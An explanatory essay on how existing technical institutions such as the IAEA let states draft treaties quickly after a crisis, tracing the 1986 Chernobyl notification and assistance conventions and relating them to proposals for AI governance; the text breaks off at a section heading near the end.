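# Using Existing Technical Institutions to Draft International Treaties Quickly After a Crisis

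## What a technical institution brings to a treaty negotiation

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that binds them under international law. Governments usually need years to conclude one, but occasionally they do it in months. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states working through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted two treaties before the end of September. The common explanation is that states conclude treaties quickly after a crisis when an expert body they already accept is available to draft them. Such a body, called a technical institution, has expert staff, member states and standing rules of procedure in one technical field.

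People who work on AI governance have taken up this explanation because many of them expect governments to agree on binding rules for AI only after something has gone badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governance after a crisis "works best when it leverages pre-existing institutions". For Chernobyl, they credit the IAEA only "in part", as a venue for the negotiations, alongside a threat to human life that nobody could ignore. Their three case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, none of which quickly produced a treaty. WannaCry gives their argument some indirect support, since they blame the limited international follow-up on the absence of any institution with jurisdiction. But their evidence mostly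 concerns governance in a broad sense, and the narrower claim about fast treaties depends heavily on the single case of Chernobyl.

A stronger version of the claim is that without the IAEA, states would have had to build a forum first and would have needed years. Whether that is right depends on what the agency contributed and at which step.

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to check that the use stays peaceful. All member states sit in its General Conference, which meets once a year and can hold special sessions. A smaller group of them, the Board of Governors, directs the agency between conferences. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director General, prepares drafts and runs meetings but does not vote. Its Office of Legal Affairs also holds a yearly event to get more governments to join the treaties in the agency's care, according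 to Nuclear Engineering International. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's 1987 overview in the agency's bulletin, notes that the IAEA's Statute does not expressly list the making of conventions among its functions. States had still concluded at least four under its auspices by that year.

### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty starts with a mandate, the formal decision by which member states tell a body what to negotiate or draft. Someone then writes a working draft, and delegates negotiate, starting from that text, until they can adopt a treaty text. Adoption fixes the wording but does not yet bind any state. Under the default rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every state that took part in drawing up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt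 it, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

Signature comes next, though outsiders often mistake it for the last step. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing a treaty that requires ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue the process and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound later, through ratification or an equivalent act. The interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. When the treaty enters into force, it begins to bind the states that have consented.

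The United Nations took up the subject of the Vienna Convention in 1949. The General Assembly called a conference by resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967, and delegates met for two sessions, in the spring of 1968 and the spring of 1969. They adopted the text on 22 May 1969, and it opened for signature the next day. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, about thirteen years after the first of those resolutions. Delegates spent roughly fifteen weeks of that time in session, and more than ten years passed after the text was final. A convention that codifies a whole branch of law is an extreme case, but the long wait after adoption is a warning not to assume that a treaty drafted quickly will enter into force quickly.

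An institution can save time at every stage up to adoption. It can give the mandate at a meeting of its own board, write the working draft, and host the negotiations under rules its members already know. It can also reduce the paperwork. A delegate normally needs "full powers", a document in which a government authorises a person to act for it. Under the United Nations convention, a representative whom a state has accredited to an international organisation can adopt a treaty text there without this document, though the exemption covers only adoption.

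Consent stays with governments, and no secretariat can hurry a parliament. What drafters can do is write the final clauses, the procedural articles at the end of a treaty, so that they add no delay of their own:

- They can let a state bind itself by signature alone, if its domestic law allows that.
- They can set a low number of consenting states for entry into force. If the text is silent and the states agree on nothing else, the treaty waits for every negotiating state, which is the slowest rule available.
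- They can provide for provisional application, under which states apply all or part of the treaty before it enters into force.

The UN Treaty Section's handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) warns that final clauses, though they look procedural, can significantly affect a treaty's substance. These clauses help governments that want to act, but a government that does not want to be bound can decline to ratify.

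Legal scholars disagree about how much weight to give organisations in treaty-making. On the classical view, a treaty is the purest expression of sovereignty because it requires the genuine consent of states. Alvarez (2002) challenged that view in *The New Treaty Makers*, arguing that international organisations have changed both how negotiations begin and what they produce. The two observations are compatible because an organisation has the most influence early, while the agenda and first draft are still open, and governments keep an absolute veto at the end.

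### Six functions that save time

Foreign ministries could in principle organise a negotiation among themselves. Six functions explain most of the time that an existing institution can save them.

1. Membership that includes the rivals. States in a dispute can lose months over who sends the invitations and who hosts the talks, and a body to which all of them already belong spares them that argument. This is convening legitimacy: the acceptance by states, rivals included, that a body may call them together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western economies, had a nuclear agency of its own in 1986, but the Soviet Union was not a member. It was a member of the IAEA.

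2. A procedure for giving a mandate fast. If a standing board can meet in special session, drafting can start while the crisis still has everyone's attention. The General Assembly's conference on treaty law, by comparison, opened more than fifteen months after the first resolution that called for it.

3. Staff who combine technical and legal skill. A clause on radioactive releases has to make sense to a physicist and hold up before a lawyer, and colleagues in one secretariat can settle its wording without a round of letters between ministries. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, according to a United Nations review of treaty-making, the governing bodies or the secretariat usually form a view of what type of instrument to develop at an early stage. Skill without money does not help much, though. The General Assembly asked for a new edition of the handbook on final clauses in December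 1981, and the UN Secretariat, short of resources, published it in 2003.

4. Agreed vocabulary and units. Delegates who already share definitions can spend their sessions on duties and leave the dictionary alone. The Statute of the IAEA empowers the agency to establish or adopt safety standards, so nuclear regulators had common terms on hand before any treaty called for them. The agency's recommendations on guarding nuclear material, first issued in 1972, came to sort that material into categories by hazard. A convention of 1979 then tied its required levels of protection to such categories.

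5. Existing texts to start from. Negotiators who begin with wording that states have already seen in voluntary form can skip the rounds in which each delegation tables a draft of its own. The usual source is a set of non-binding guidelines, agreed recommendations that create no legal duty. The IAEA had two such sets on nuclear accidents by 1985.

6. A body able to carry out the treaty afterwards. If the organisation exists, nobody has to design, fund and staff a new one before signing, and negotiators can hand it questions they have not answered yet. Watanabe describes a good example. In 1972 states concluded a convention on dumping waste at sea, which prohibits the dumping of high-level radioactive waste, and they left it to the IAEA to define what counts as high-level. The agency supplied a provisional definition in 1974 and revised it twice by 1985. Had the conference insisted on settling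 the definition itself, the treaty would presumably have come later.

Drafters can get part of the benefit of the sixth function by putting technical detail into annexes. According to the United Nations review's account of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), technical annexes need constant revision and are not difficult to amend so long as they stay outside the main body of the instrument. But someone competent still has to revise them, which is another reason to have a standing body with staff.

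Some of the six functions could be improvised much faster than others. In an emergency, a willing government could lend lawyers, pay for interpreters and propose a draft within weeks, but it could not supply definitions developed and shared over a decade, or a forum that rival states already belong to. If that is right, a field that lacks only staff or a first draft is in a much better position than one that lacks shared definitions or a forum rivals will join, even though both would count as incomplete on a checklist.

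Even a capable secretariat still needs national officials. UNEP told the same review that involving government experts early is essential to success. One plausible reason is that officials who helped write a text can defend it at home, where the process slows down.

### Why a few months can matter

All of this assumes that drafting a treaty quickly is worthwhile, but a careful treaty in five years might well be better than a hasty one in five months. The argument for haste depends on a view of how political change happens, and the best-known version comes from the political scientist John Kingdon.

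Kingdon described policy-making as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, an accident or a shocking statistic convinces people that something is wrong. In the solution stream, specialists work out proposals, often for years and without anyone in power asking for them. The politics stream consists of public mood, changes of leadership and pressure from interest groups. When the three come together, a change that was blocked becomes possible for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who wait with a proposal and attach it to the problem of the day.

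Wilkinson and colleagues use the closely related idea of a "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and can overcome vetoes. The opportunity ends when attention shifts, interest groups harden their positions again, or a new crisis arrives. They write that crises "accelerate the use of" legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures, "but rarely create them from scratch."

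In Kingdon's terms, a technical institution works mainly in the solution stream, keeping proposals alive in the years when no minister is interested. It can also contribute to the problem stream, because its experts can establish what happened and say so with some authority, and its director may be an effective policy entrepreneur. It has little control over the politics stream. If drafting begins only when the policy window opens, the whole negotiation has to finish before attention moves on. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare off-the-shelf treaties, drafted before a crisis so that states can take them up when one comes.

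The Chatham House paper lists four characteristics of the events most likely to yield durable rules: the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all major powers alike, experts in the field already have legitimacy, and some mechanism for coordination already exists. Preparation can supply only the last two.

The IAEA's record allows a rough comparison between treaty-making with a window and without one. The 1979 convention on guarding nuclear material met much of the checklist, since the agency hosted the talks and its recommendations supplied a text and a vocabulary, but no crisis like Chernobyl had prompted it. According to Watanabe, the agency issued the recommendations in 1972, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised the possibility of a convention in 1975, states adopted one in 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987. The post-Chernobyl convention on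 emergency assistance entered into force in the same month, only five months after states adopted it. The crisis does not account for the whole difference, because the two treaties impose different obligations (the older one obliges parties to make offences such as nuclear theft serious crimes and to prosecute or extradite offenders) and their final clauses may explain part of the gap. But the institution was the same in both cases, and its presence alone did not make the earlier treaty fast.

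## How the IAEA prepared before Chernobyl

According to Watanabe, the IAEA has had a plan since 1959 for arranging help to any member state after an accident with radioactive materials. Between then and Chernobyl in 1986, agency staff and visiting experts produced model agreements, safety guides and two sets of guidelines, but wrote almost none of it with a worldwide treaty in mind. The United States sought such a treaty from 1981, but other governments would accept only advice. So when drafters needed a text quickly after Chernobyl, most of their material came from routine work or from that failed attempt.

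### Three roles and what each one built

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historian's response to proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the IAEA, Röhrlich notes that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. She adds that states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, which were not the most foolproof. Making conventions was not one of the new agency's three main jobs.

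The IAEA's best-known work is safeguards, the inspections that check that a state does not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave the agency a much larger inspection task. Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, even when they agreed on little else. Through safeguards, governments in both blocs grew used to dealing with agency staff on matters close to national security, and the agency came to employ people with first-hand knowledge of nuclear plants. This experience presumably helped with the later accident treaties.

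The agency also writes safety standards. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed this work seven months before Chernobyl in *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985). The GAO found that the agency had begun its standards programme for power reactors in 1974 and had published 43 of a planned 61 codes and guides, on subjects from siting to quality assurance. These were recommendations that the agency expected states to follow in projects it assisted, but national authorities kept the final decision. In the programme, experts from many countries argued over technical wording when nobody's legal obligations depended on the result.

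Technical assistance, the third role, consists mainly of training, equipment and expert visits. The GAO found that almost 350 people from more than 20 developing countries attended the agency's safety courses over about four years. Assistance gave countries with few or no reactors a reason to care about the agency, and it let the staff see whether their guidance worked in practice. In *The Agency's role in emergency planning and preparedness for nuclear accidents*, Collins and Emmerson describe a case from their own work in the agency's safety division. In June 1981 Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither bloc, asked the agency to review the emergency plans for its Krško power plant. It then sent five people to the agency's first course on emergency planning. In November 1982 an agency team watched a two-day exercise at Krško that involved about 70,000 people.

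These preparations did not cost much. According to the GAO, the IAEA's whole nuclear safety programme had 30 professional staff and cost a little over $5 million a year.

The three roles had created only limited trust by 1985. The agency had been trying since 1982 to build a worldwide system in which countries would report incidents at their reactors. The Soviet Union agreed to take part in 1983, and that September its delegates reported a serious accident for the first time, a 1982 fire at a plant in Soviet Armenia that disabled both the plant's controls and its safety controls. The United States held back. American officials told the GAO that the Soviet Union might collect the results of costly American analysis and return little of value, and that Western countries already had a reporting system through the OECD's nuclear agency. The Americans, at least, did not trust the Soviets to be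 open about what had gone wrong, but both sides accepted the IAEA as a place to meet, which was enough to give it convening legitimacy.

### The early accident texts

The 1959 plan provided for help, but a foreign team that enters a country after an accident also needs to know who commands it, who pays and who is responsible if it makes things worse. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden agreed on such terms with each other and with the agency in the *Nordic Mutual Emergency Assistance Agreement in Connection with Radiation Accidents* (1963). Under its first article, the state that asks for help "shall have full responsibility for the use of the assistance". The agreement also took effect quickly, eight months after signature. According to an IAEA circular of July 1966, Norway's ratification on 19 June 1964 was enough to bring it into force because Sweden had signed without reserving the right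 to ratify later.

In 1964 the IAEA's General Conference asked the Board of Governors to encourage more emergency agreements between two or more members and the agency. A committee of experts drafted provisions in 1965, a committee of the whole Board revised them in 1966, and the agency sent member states a bilateral and a multilateral model agreement in June 1967 (Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, in the agency's bulletin, autumn 1986).

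The models led to no new agreements with the agency, and in 1986 the Nordic agreement was still the only one between the agency and member states. European neighbours signed several bilateral agreements between 1977 and 1982 on early warning, exchange of information and mutual help, though it is unclear how much the models influenced them. France's agreements with Switzerland and West Germany were surprisingly broad, covering any event with radiological effects across the border and exempting only information that was secret for military reasons.

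### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radioactivity escaped, and no other country suffered harm. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but the accident led to no treaty. Its main lessons concerned operator training, emergency planning and regulation, which the United States could improve on its own.

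The accident did show how much help a damaged reactor can need. According to the GAO, the technical support staff on site grew from 10 people to almost 2,000 within two weeks, and specialists from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan took part in the recovery. Few countries could have found that many people at home. In 1982 the IAEA surveyed its members, and 44 of the 56 countries that answered said they might need outside help after a serious accident.

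The IAEA responded to Three Mile Island through its existing programmes. Its staff reassessed the reactor safety standards, which stayed voluntary. From 1982, the agency sent Operational Safety Review Teams of eight to ten experts to plants for about three weeks at the host government's request. Each team left a report of recommendations, which the government was free to ignore. The agency also published new guides on emergency planning in 1981 and 1982 and began to teach the subject.

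It is harder to establish how far Three Mile Island led to the two sets of guidelines on accidents. *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, an unsigned and undated account, says the accident prompted the agency to issue them, but documents from the time are less definite. Neither set of guidelines mentions the accident. In 1983, Collins and Emmerson argued for mutual assistance in general terms and mentioned Three Mile Island only to say that, even before it happened, experts had understood the importance of assessing accidents. The idea of mutual assistance was also twenty years old by 1979. However, the United States began the campaign for a convention two years after the accident, and the GAO used Three Mile Island to illustrate why outside help might be necessary. The accident most likely revived an old project by giving it a powerful sponsor.

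### A convention refused, and guidelines instead

In 1981 the United States proposed a convention that would set the legal terms of emergency assistance in advance. State Department officials doubted that anyone would send help without protection from lawsuits. An adviser could face legal action over the consequences of advice to a reactor operator, and local authorities might try to tax or seize a foreign team's equipment.

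Some European governments questioned whether a convention was needed. In February 1982, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States offered the Board a compromise resolution that called only for experts to study the problem. Fifty-four experts from 31 member states and two international organisations, including Americans and Soviets, met that summer. According to the GAO, they adopted the substance of the American position but recommended that the agency publish it as an information circular rather than a convention, which could take considerable time. The Board agreed in September. A second group, from 22 states, then recommended a text at a five-day meeting in April 1983.

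The result, which the agency numbered INFCIRC/310, was the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). It deals with the State Department's worries almost one by one:

- Control. The state that asks for help should direct it on its own territory, while the head of the foreign team keeps immediate command of the team's staff.
- Costs. The requesting state should repay the helper's reasonable costs unless the two agree otherwise. The helper may waive some of them, such as the salaries of its own officials.
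- Liability. The helper should not be liable for deaths, injuries or damage that result from the accident or from the help. If third parties sue, the requesting state should take on the defence.
- Entry. Foreign staff should receive the privileges and immunities they need. Their equipment should come in free of duty, with protection from tax and seizure.
- Disputes. The parties should negotiate first and go to arbitration if any one of them asks for it.

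The guidelines use "should" throughout. Their rule on the control of assistance is much the same as the one in the Nordic agreement twenty years earlier, which used "shall". The guidelines also state that using them does not oblige a state to request, accept, offer or provide help.

The guidelines had two intended uses. States could treat them as a model for agreements negotiated in advance, or a country that had an accident and a country offering help could adopt them on the spot. The second use explains why the United States was willing to go without a convention. The State Department told the GAO that American interests would be fully protected if American agencies made acceptance of the guidelines a condition of their help. It did not believe that a multilateral negotiation would produce better terms. A country likely to be the helper can get most of the effect of a treaty this way, since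 the country that needs help will be in no position to refuse.

The first group of experts had also noticed that a serious accident near a border could affect a neighbour with no nuclear expertise. Another group, with members from 19 states, again including both superpowers, took up that problem in May 1984. The IAEA published the group's recommendations as INFCIRC/321, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

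The experts' most important product was a notification trigger, the condition that decides which events a state should report, although reporting was still voluntary. They considered an event reportable if it involved an actual or potential release of radioactive material that had crossed or might cross an international boundary, and that "could be of radiological safety significance". They advised states to set the threshold with a range of accidents in mind rather than a single reference case. They also added a simpler test for everyday practice, based on plants' existing emergency plans, which sorted emergencies into categories and defined planning zones around the site. If an emergency was serious enough under the plan to alert authorities outside the plant, and a planning zone reached across the border, the neighbouring state should hear of it "forthwith".

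The rest of INFCIRC/321 is practical. It lists what a warning should contain:

- which facility is involved
- what happened, when, and how it may develop
- what kind of release there has been
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- what protective measures the authorities have taken or recommended
- the results of environmental monitoring.

The experts also wanted contact points available around the clock, frequent tests of the communication lines, a way to verify that a warning was genuine, and joint exercises.

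Parts of this text look weak in hindsight. The experts wrote for neighbouring countries, and a test that depends on planning zones helps only when a plant is close to a border. They also thought that when a neighbour acted on a notification, its protective measures should not normally be earlier or stricter than those of the country where the accident happened, which would suit a government that wanted to play an accident down. Neither set of guidelines mentions military accidents, which the French bilateral agreements had partly covered.

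### Why advice was acceptable when law was not

The GAO recorded several objections to a convention. Some governments worried about contingent liabilities, the costs they might have to bear in a future accident. Others thought a convention would take too much work to negotiate and ratify. Many felt it would intrude on domestic matters such as nuclear safety regulation. Guidelines avoided these problems because a government could ignore any provision it disliked.

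Collins and colleagues describe indifference as another obstacle. Officials were glad to have guidance and knew where to find it, but they expected never to need it, so it sat unused on library shelves. The three wrote as agency employees who wanted more money for the agency's missions and training, which is a reason to discount their complaint somewhat, but it fits what happened to the 1967 models.

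A disaster can end a government's indifference overnight. The government's concern for sovereignty and fear of open-ended costs will probably remain, but they may matter less once it also fears another accident. The wording that experts agreed on before the disaster is still available. In May 1985 the State Department wrote that it saw "no prospect of an imminent change" in the refusal to negotiate a convention, but states adopted two conventions sixteen months later.

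The guidelines were also only advice, so they could not compel a country to report an accident. The Soviet Union had helped draft the guidelines on reporting but still took nearly three days to disclose the accident at Chernobyl. When reporters asked the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, what difference a treaty would have made, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

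### The physical protection convention

The agency had already turned recommendations into binding law once, without the pressure of a disaster, in the 1979 convention on the physical protection of nuclear material. That convention entered into force in 1987, fifteen years after the first recommendations. Its drafters arguably had better material than the drafters of 1986, because those recommendations had been in use for several years, whereas INFCIRC/321 was only sixteen months old when the Board ordered a treaty on the same subject.

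The older convention also requires more of states than changes to their criminal law, which probably explains some of the delay. According to Watanabe, a party must ensure that nuclear material in international transport is protected to an agreed level, and it may not export or import such material without assurances of that protection. It must also help recover stolen material when another state asks, even one that has not joined the convention.

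The slow pace does not seem to have been unusual for the agency's conventions. In 1963, states adopted the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, which makes a plant's operator pay for the harm an accident causes. It took fourteen years to enter into force, and by 1987 it had only ten parties, which did not include the United States or the Soviet Union. The physical protection convention did considerably better, since both countries signed it.

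### Which preparations proved reusable

When the Board ordered the two treaties in May 1986, it told the drafters to take INFCIRC/310 and INFCIRC/321 into account, Collins and colleagues report. The easiest parts to reuse were self-contained clauses on problems that any two countries would face. According to the Los Angeles Times's summary, the emergency-aid treaty covers immunity from legal proceedings and tax, payment for help, the return of equipment and the settlement of disputes, all of which INFCIRC/310 had dealt with. The definition of a reportable event was just as easy to reuse. The experts had written it without deciding whether anyone had to report such an event, so negotiators could keep the definition and add a duty to report.

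Advice on cross-border evacuation, joint exercises and matching planning zones was less useful for a worldwide treaty because these matters depend on local geography and concern two neighbours and a particular plant. The 1967 models had a different weakness because they were complete agreements, useful only to governments that already wanted to conclude one. For nineteen years, no government did so with the agency.

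Besides text that could be reused in a treaty, the IAEA already had a list of the authorities and contact points that each country had named for nuclear emergencies. A duty to warn other countries is of little use without such a list. American and Soviet experts had also sat in the same drafting groups in 1982 and 1984, so both countries' positions on most technical points were known before treaty negotiations began.

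Experts drafted the guidelines in three short meetings. The IAEA already had the staff and the membership, so this took few extra resources, and it could produce texts that might never be used. But the experts had left aside the contested question of military accidents, so in 1986, when several governments wanted the new warning duty to cover nuclear weapons, the negotiators had no agreed wording to start from.

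## From the Chernobyl accident to two treaties in five months

The IAEA's member states adopted the two treaties on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the accident at Chernobyl. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn others when an accident may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets the terms on which states request and provide help.

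The fullest account of the drafting is the report that the Board of Governors sent to the General Conference that September, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). It contains both draft treaties, the main proposals that failed, and a summary record of the last meeting of the government experts who negotiated the texts. Together with the dates that Watanabe gives for entry into force, it yields this timeline:

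| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | Accident at Chernobyl | |
| 21 May | Board of Governors gives the mandate | 25 |
| 21 July | Experts from 62 states begin to negotiate in Vienna | 61 |
| 15 August | Experts agree on both drafts | 25 |
| 22 September | Board commends the drafts to member states | 38 |
| 26 September | General Conference adopts both treaties and opens them for signature | 4 |
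| 27 October | Notification convention enters into force | 31 |
| 26 February 1987 | Assistance convention enters into force | 122 |

The experts were in session for only 25 of the 153 days between the accident and adoption. Watanabe writes that they finished "within five weeks", but the record shows that they took less time. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, called it a "four-week meeting" in a General Assembly debate that autumn, according to a United Nations record. The longest steps were the 61 days of preparation and the 42 days between the experts' agreement and adoption. A body that already had a finished working draft could presumably have saved some weeks, although governments also needed the time to decide what they wanted.

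### Sixty-one days of preparation

Several governments asked for a treaty almost at once. Australia's expert told the drafting meeting that in early May his country had proposed agreements on notification and emergency assistance. West Germany pressed for special sessions of the Board and the General Conference. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. At about the same time, Austria's chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, proposed to his parliament conventions on notification and emergency assistance.

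The Soviet government's willingness to work with the agency probably mattered as much as this demand. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), Blix travelled to the Soviet Union with two nuclear experts a week after the accident, flew over the damaged plant, and discussed with Soviet officials what the agency should do next. The officials agreed to supply information for an international review of the accident. If they had refused, the other members could still have written a treaty, but the Soviet Union might not have joined it.

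The Board gave a short, loose mandate for two agreements, one on "early notification and comprehensive information about nuclear accidents with possible transboundary effects", as Italy's expert quoted it, and one on assistance. A loose mandate is quick to approve because nobody has to settle the hard questions first. The looseness became a disadvantage in August, when some experts rejected an Italian proposal as outside the mandate and the Italian expert replied that the Board's decision was hardly precise.

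The secretariat then wrote a working draft of each treaty, so delegates had a complete text when they arrived. Australia's expert called the drafts "invaluable", and Chile's said the final versions were more comprehensive and better reflected delegations' interests. Governments prepared too; Denmark, for instance, sent every member state a memorandum with its views on notification before the Board's June meeting.

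The agency also had to arrange for the treaties to be adopted. The Board's request for a special session of the General Conference reached Blix on 13 June, according to the IAEA agenda for that session. The Conference's rules require such a session within 90 days of a request, but the Board chose 24 September, 103 days later, so that the session would come just before the regular annual one. The delegates began by suspending the 90-day rule. One advantage of using a standing body was that the annual meeting was already scheduled, and many governments sent ministers.

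### What the drafts took from the guidelines

The assistance convention closely follows the agency's 1984 guidelines on control, costs, immunity and lawsuits. Its preamble mentions the agency's work on guidelines, and most of the treaty would have been familiar to anyone who knew that work.

The notification convention's central phrase, "radiological safety significance", comes from the 1985 guidelines, as does most of its list of what a warning should contain. But the convention is more exact about the release, whose physical and chemical form, quantity, composition and effective height should be included as far as practicable. Specialists need these details to predict where a radioactive cloud will go.

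The convention left out other parts of the 1985 guidelines. Argentina's expert complained that it did not reflect all the recommendations on reportable events and joint emergency planning, and he wanted technical committees to continue the work. Iran proposed a mild reference to planning in the article on bilateral agreements, and even offered to delete the word "emergency" from it. Only the United States objected, and the reference was dropped. The U.S. expert considered the convention adequate without additional arrangements.

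The existing guidelines shortened the drafting, but they were evidently not enough without the accident, which led governments to agree to draft the conventions. The American expert told the meeting that other governments had not been ready for a convention until the previous few months, and the Austrian expert said that turning the guidelines into draft conventions had required considerable political will.

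### Four weeks in Vienna

More than half of the agency's 113 member states sent experts, and ten international organisations sent representatives. The meeting elected a Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, as chairman, with vice-chairmen from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. The United States, the Soviet Union and China took part, as did Israel and both Koreas. Iran and Iraq, then at war with each other, both attended and at one point supported the same amendment. A group of governments acting on their own would have struggled to bring all these states together in three months.

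The experts divided into three working groups. Group A worked on which accidents states would have to report under the notification convention. Group B probably worked on the assistance convention, though the record of the final meeting does not describe its task. Group C dealt with reservations (statements by which a state excludes part of a treaty for itself) and with consistent wording across the two texts. Both drafts had reached a third revision by 13 August, and the experts approved a corrected version of that revision on 15 August.

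The drafters finished before Soviet specialists presented their account of the accident at a separate meeting in Vienna, which ran from 25 to 29 August according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987). Blix said that more than 500 nuclear experts attended. The drafters could work without an agreed explanation of why the reactor had failed because warning and help are useful whatever the cause of an accident. A treaty on reactor design or operator training would have depended on that explanation. Blix told the General Conference in September that another group of government experts would take up binding safety standards later in the year, and he expected this to be difficult because reactors differ in type and location.

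### Must a state report an accident with a nuclear weapon?

The hardest dispute was over whether states should have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. For a country downwind, it makes no difference whether radioactive material comes from a power station or a damaged warhead. Most delegations wanted the widest possible duty to report, but a military power that reports a weapons accident may also reveal where its weapons are and how they fail.

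In the final week, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that the convention cover any nuclear accident or radiological emergency on a state's territory or within activities under its control. France was a nuclear-weapon state, so the division was not simply between states with weapons and states without. Iran also proposed a version that explicitly named nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Responding to the main objections, India's expert argued that if safety devices made weapons accidents as unlikely as the military powers claimed, those powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to refuse. He added that national security did not justify refusing either, because neighbours needed only an immediate warning.

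The United States wanted the treaty to concentrate on reactors and the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants that make, process and store reactor fuel. Its expert argued on technical grounds that weapons accidents were not hazardous enough to include in a treaty with such detailed duties. He said his government would report them voluntarily, as national policy. Until the day before the meeting closed, he had instructions to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit".

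According to Australia's expert, three of the five nuclear-weapon states favoured the broadest coverage from the beginning and two did not. Iran's expert also blamed "two countries" for blocking the wider text. The United States was clearly one of them. The other is not named in the record, but the British expert said the eventual compromise fully matched the position her government had often outlined, which suggests it was the United Kingdom.

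Other delegations sought a compromise. On 13 August, Mexico proposed that for accidents outside the treaty's list, states should agree not to act contrary to its objectives and purposes. Argentina, France, India, Iran, Iraq, Spain and Turkey backed this proposal. On 14 August, Spain went further towards the American position, suggesting that the treaty also apply to any other accident that a state chose to notify. Spain had repeatedly said that it would stay out of the convention if its proposals failed, and Iran had said that it would block a consensus.

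Group A's chairman told the full meeting that evening that the group still had no solution. The next morning several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try again. He consulted the most active members of the group and the nuclear-weapon states, and by the time the final session opened at half past four he had an extra article, which became Article 3. It provides that states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents not covered by Article 1, to minimise the radiological consequences. The US government had authorised its expert to accept this wording. The expert called it a major concession and said it would be irresponsible for delegations not to go one step further when the public urgently wanted a treaty.

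The article on voluntary notification adds very little legally, because a state may always warn its neighbours if it wishes. Even the agency's duty to pass on warnings, read literally, covers only notices given under the compulsory article. The voluntary article's value was political, because it gave the military powers a provision under which they could make public promises and gave other delegations something to show for their demand.

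The promises varied in strength. The Soviet expert said that the new article "established the conditions" for his country to report accidents with nuclear weapons or explosions that had significant effects across borders, and that his country was prepared to do so. China's expert first said that his government was prepared to notify, but later in the session said only that he would recommend a declaration to that effect. The British and American experts confirmed that their governments would notify voluntarily. France regretted the limited scope, but its expert also held that every state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its security. Van Gorkom asked all five to confirm their policies at the special session. The IAEA later printed declarations on such accidents in the same volume of its legal series as the conventions.

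The compromise did cover some military activity, because the compulsory article applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including reactors on warships and at military sites. Switzerland's expert described this as the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities. India's expert called the conventions "flawed by congenital defects". Japan's expert hoped that states would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation, which is hard to reconcile with the article's use of the word "may".

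### Italy and the threshold

Italy raised a different objection, about how serious an accident must be before a state has to report it. Under the convention, the duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed a border or could do so, and if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government responsible for the accident judges both conditions first, when it has most reason to hope that the damage will stay small.

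Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed an additional test that left less to judgement. A government that took emergency measures to protect its own population after an accident would also have to warn other countries. A government knows whether it has ordered an evacuation, and other countries can often find out. The Swiss expert argued that early notice would let neighbours prepare in case the wind changed. It would also help the country where the accident happened, since prompt information limits rumours that harm tourism and trade.

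The proposal failed. Italy's expert said that he could not join any consensus on the scope of the convention, and he reserved his government's position until September. The experts nevertheless recorded that they had adopted the text by consensus, which here meant that nobody insisted on blocking it. At the special session, Italy joined the consensus on the final document and announced that it would sign both treaties, subject to ratification. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Italy's delegate still maintained that states should report all accidents, including those whose effects did not cross a border.

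Van Gorkom's procedure made it easier for dissatisfied governments to give way. Before the drafts were approved without a vote, he invited experts to make statements for the record, and he attached that record and the rejected scope proposals to his report. Delegates could therefore show their ministers that they had argued for their positions. Some also used their statements to record how they interpreted vague words. The Dutch expert, for example, said the article was implicitly understood to cover any accident serious enough to set off an extensive emergency response outside the plant. Such a statement may help in a later argument, but it has less force than the sentence the Netherlands had wanted in the treaty.

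### The price of finishing quickly

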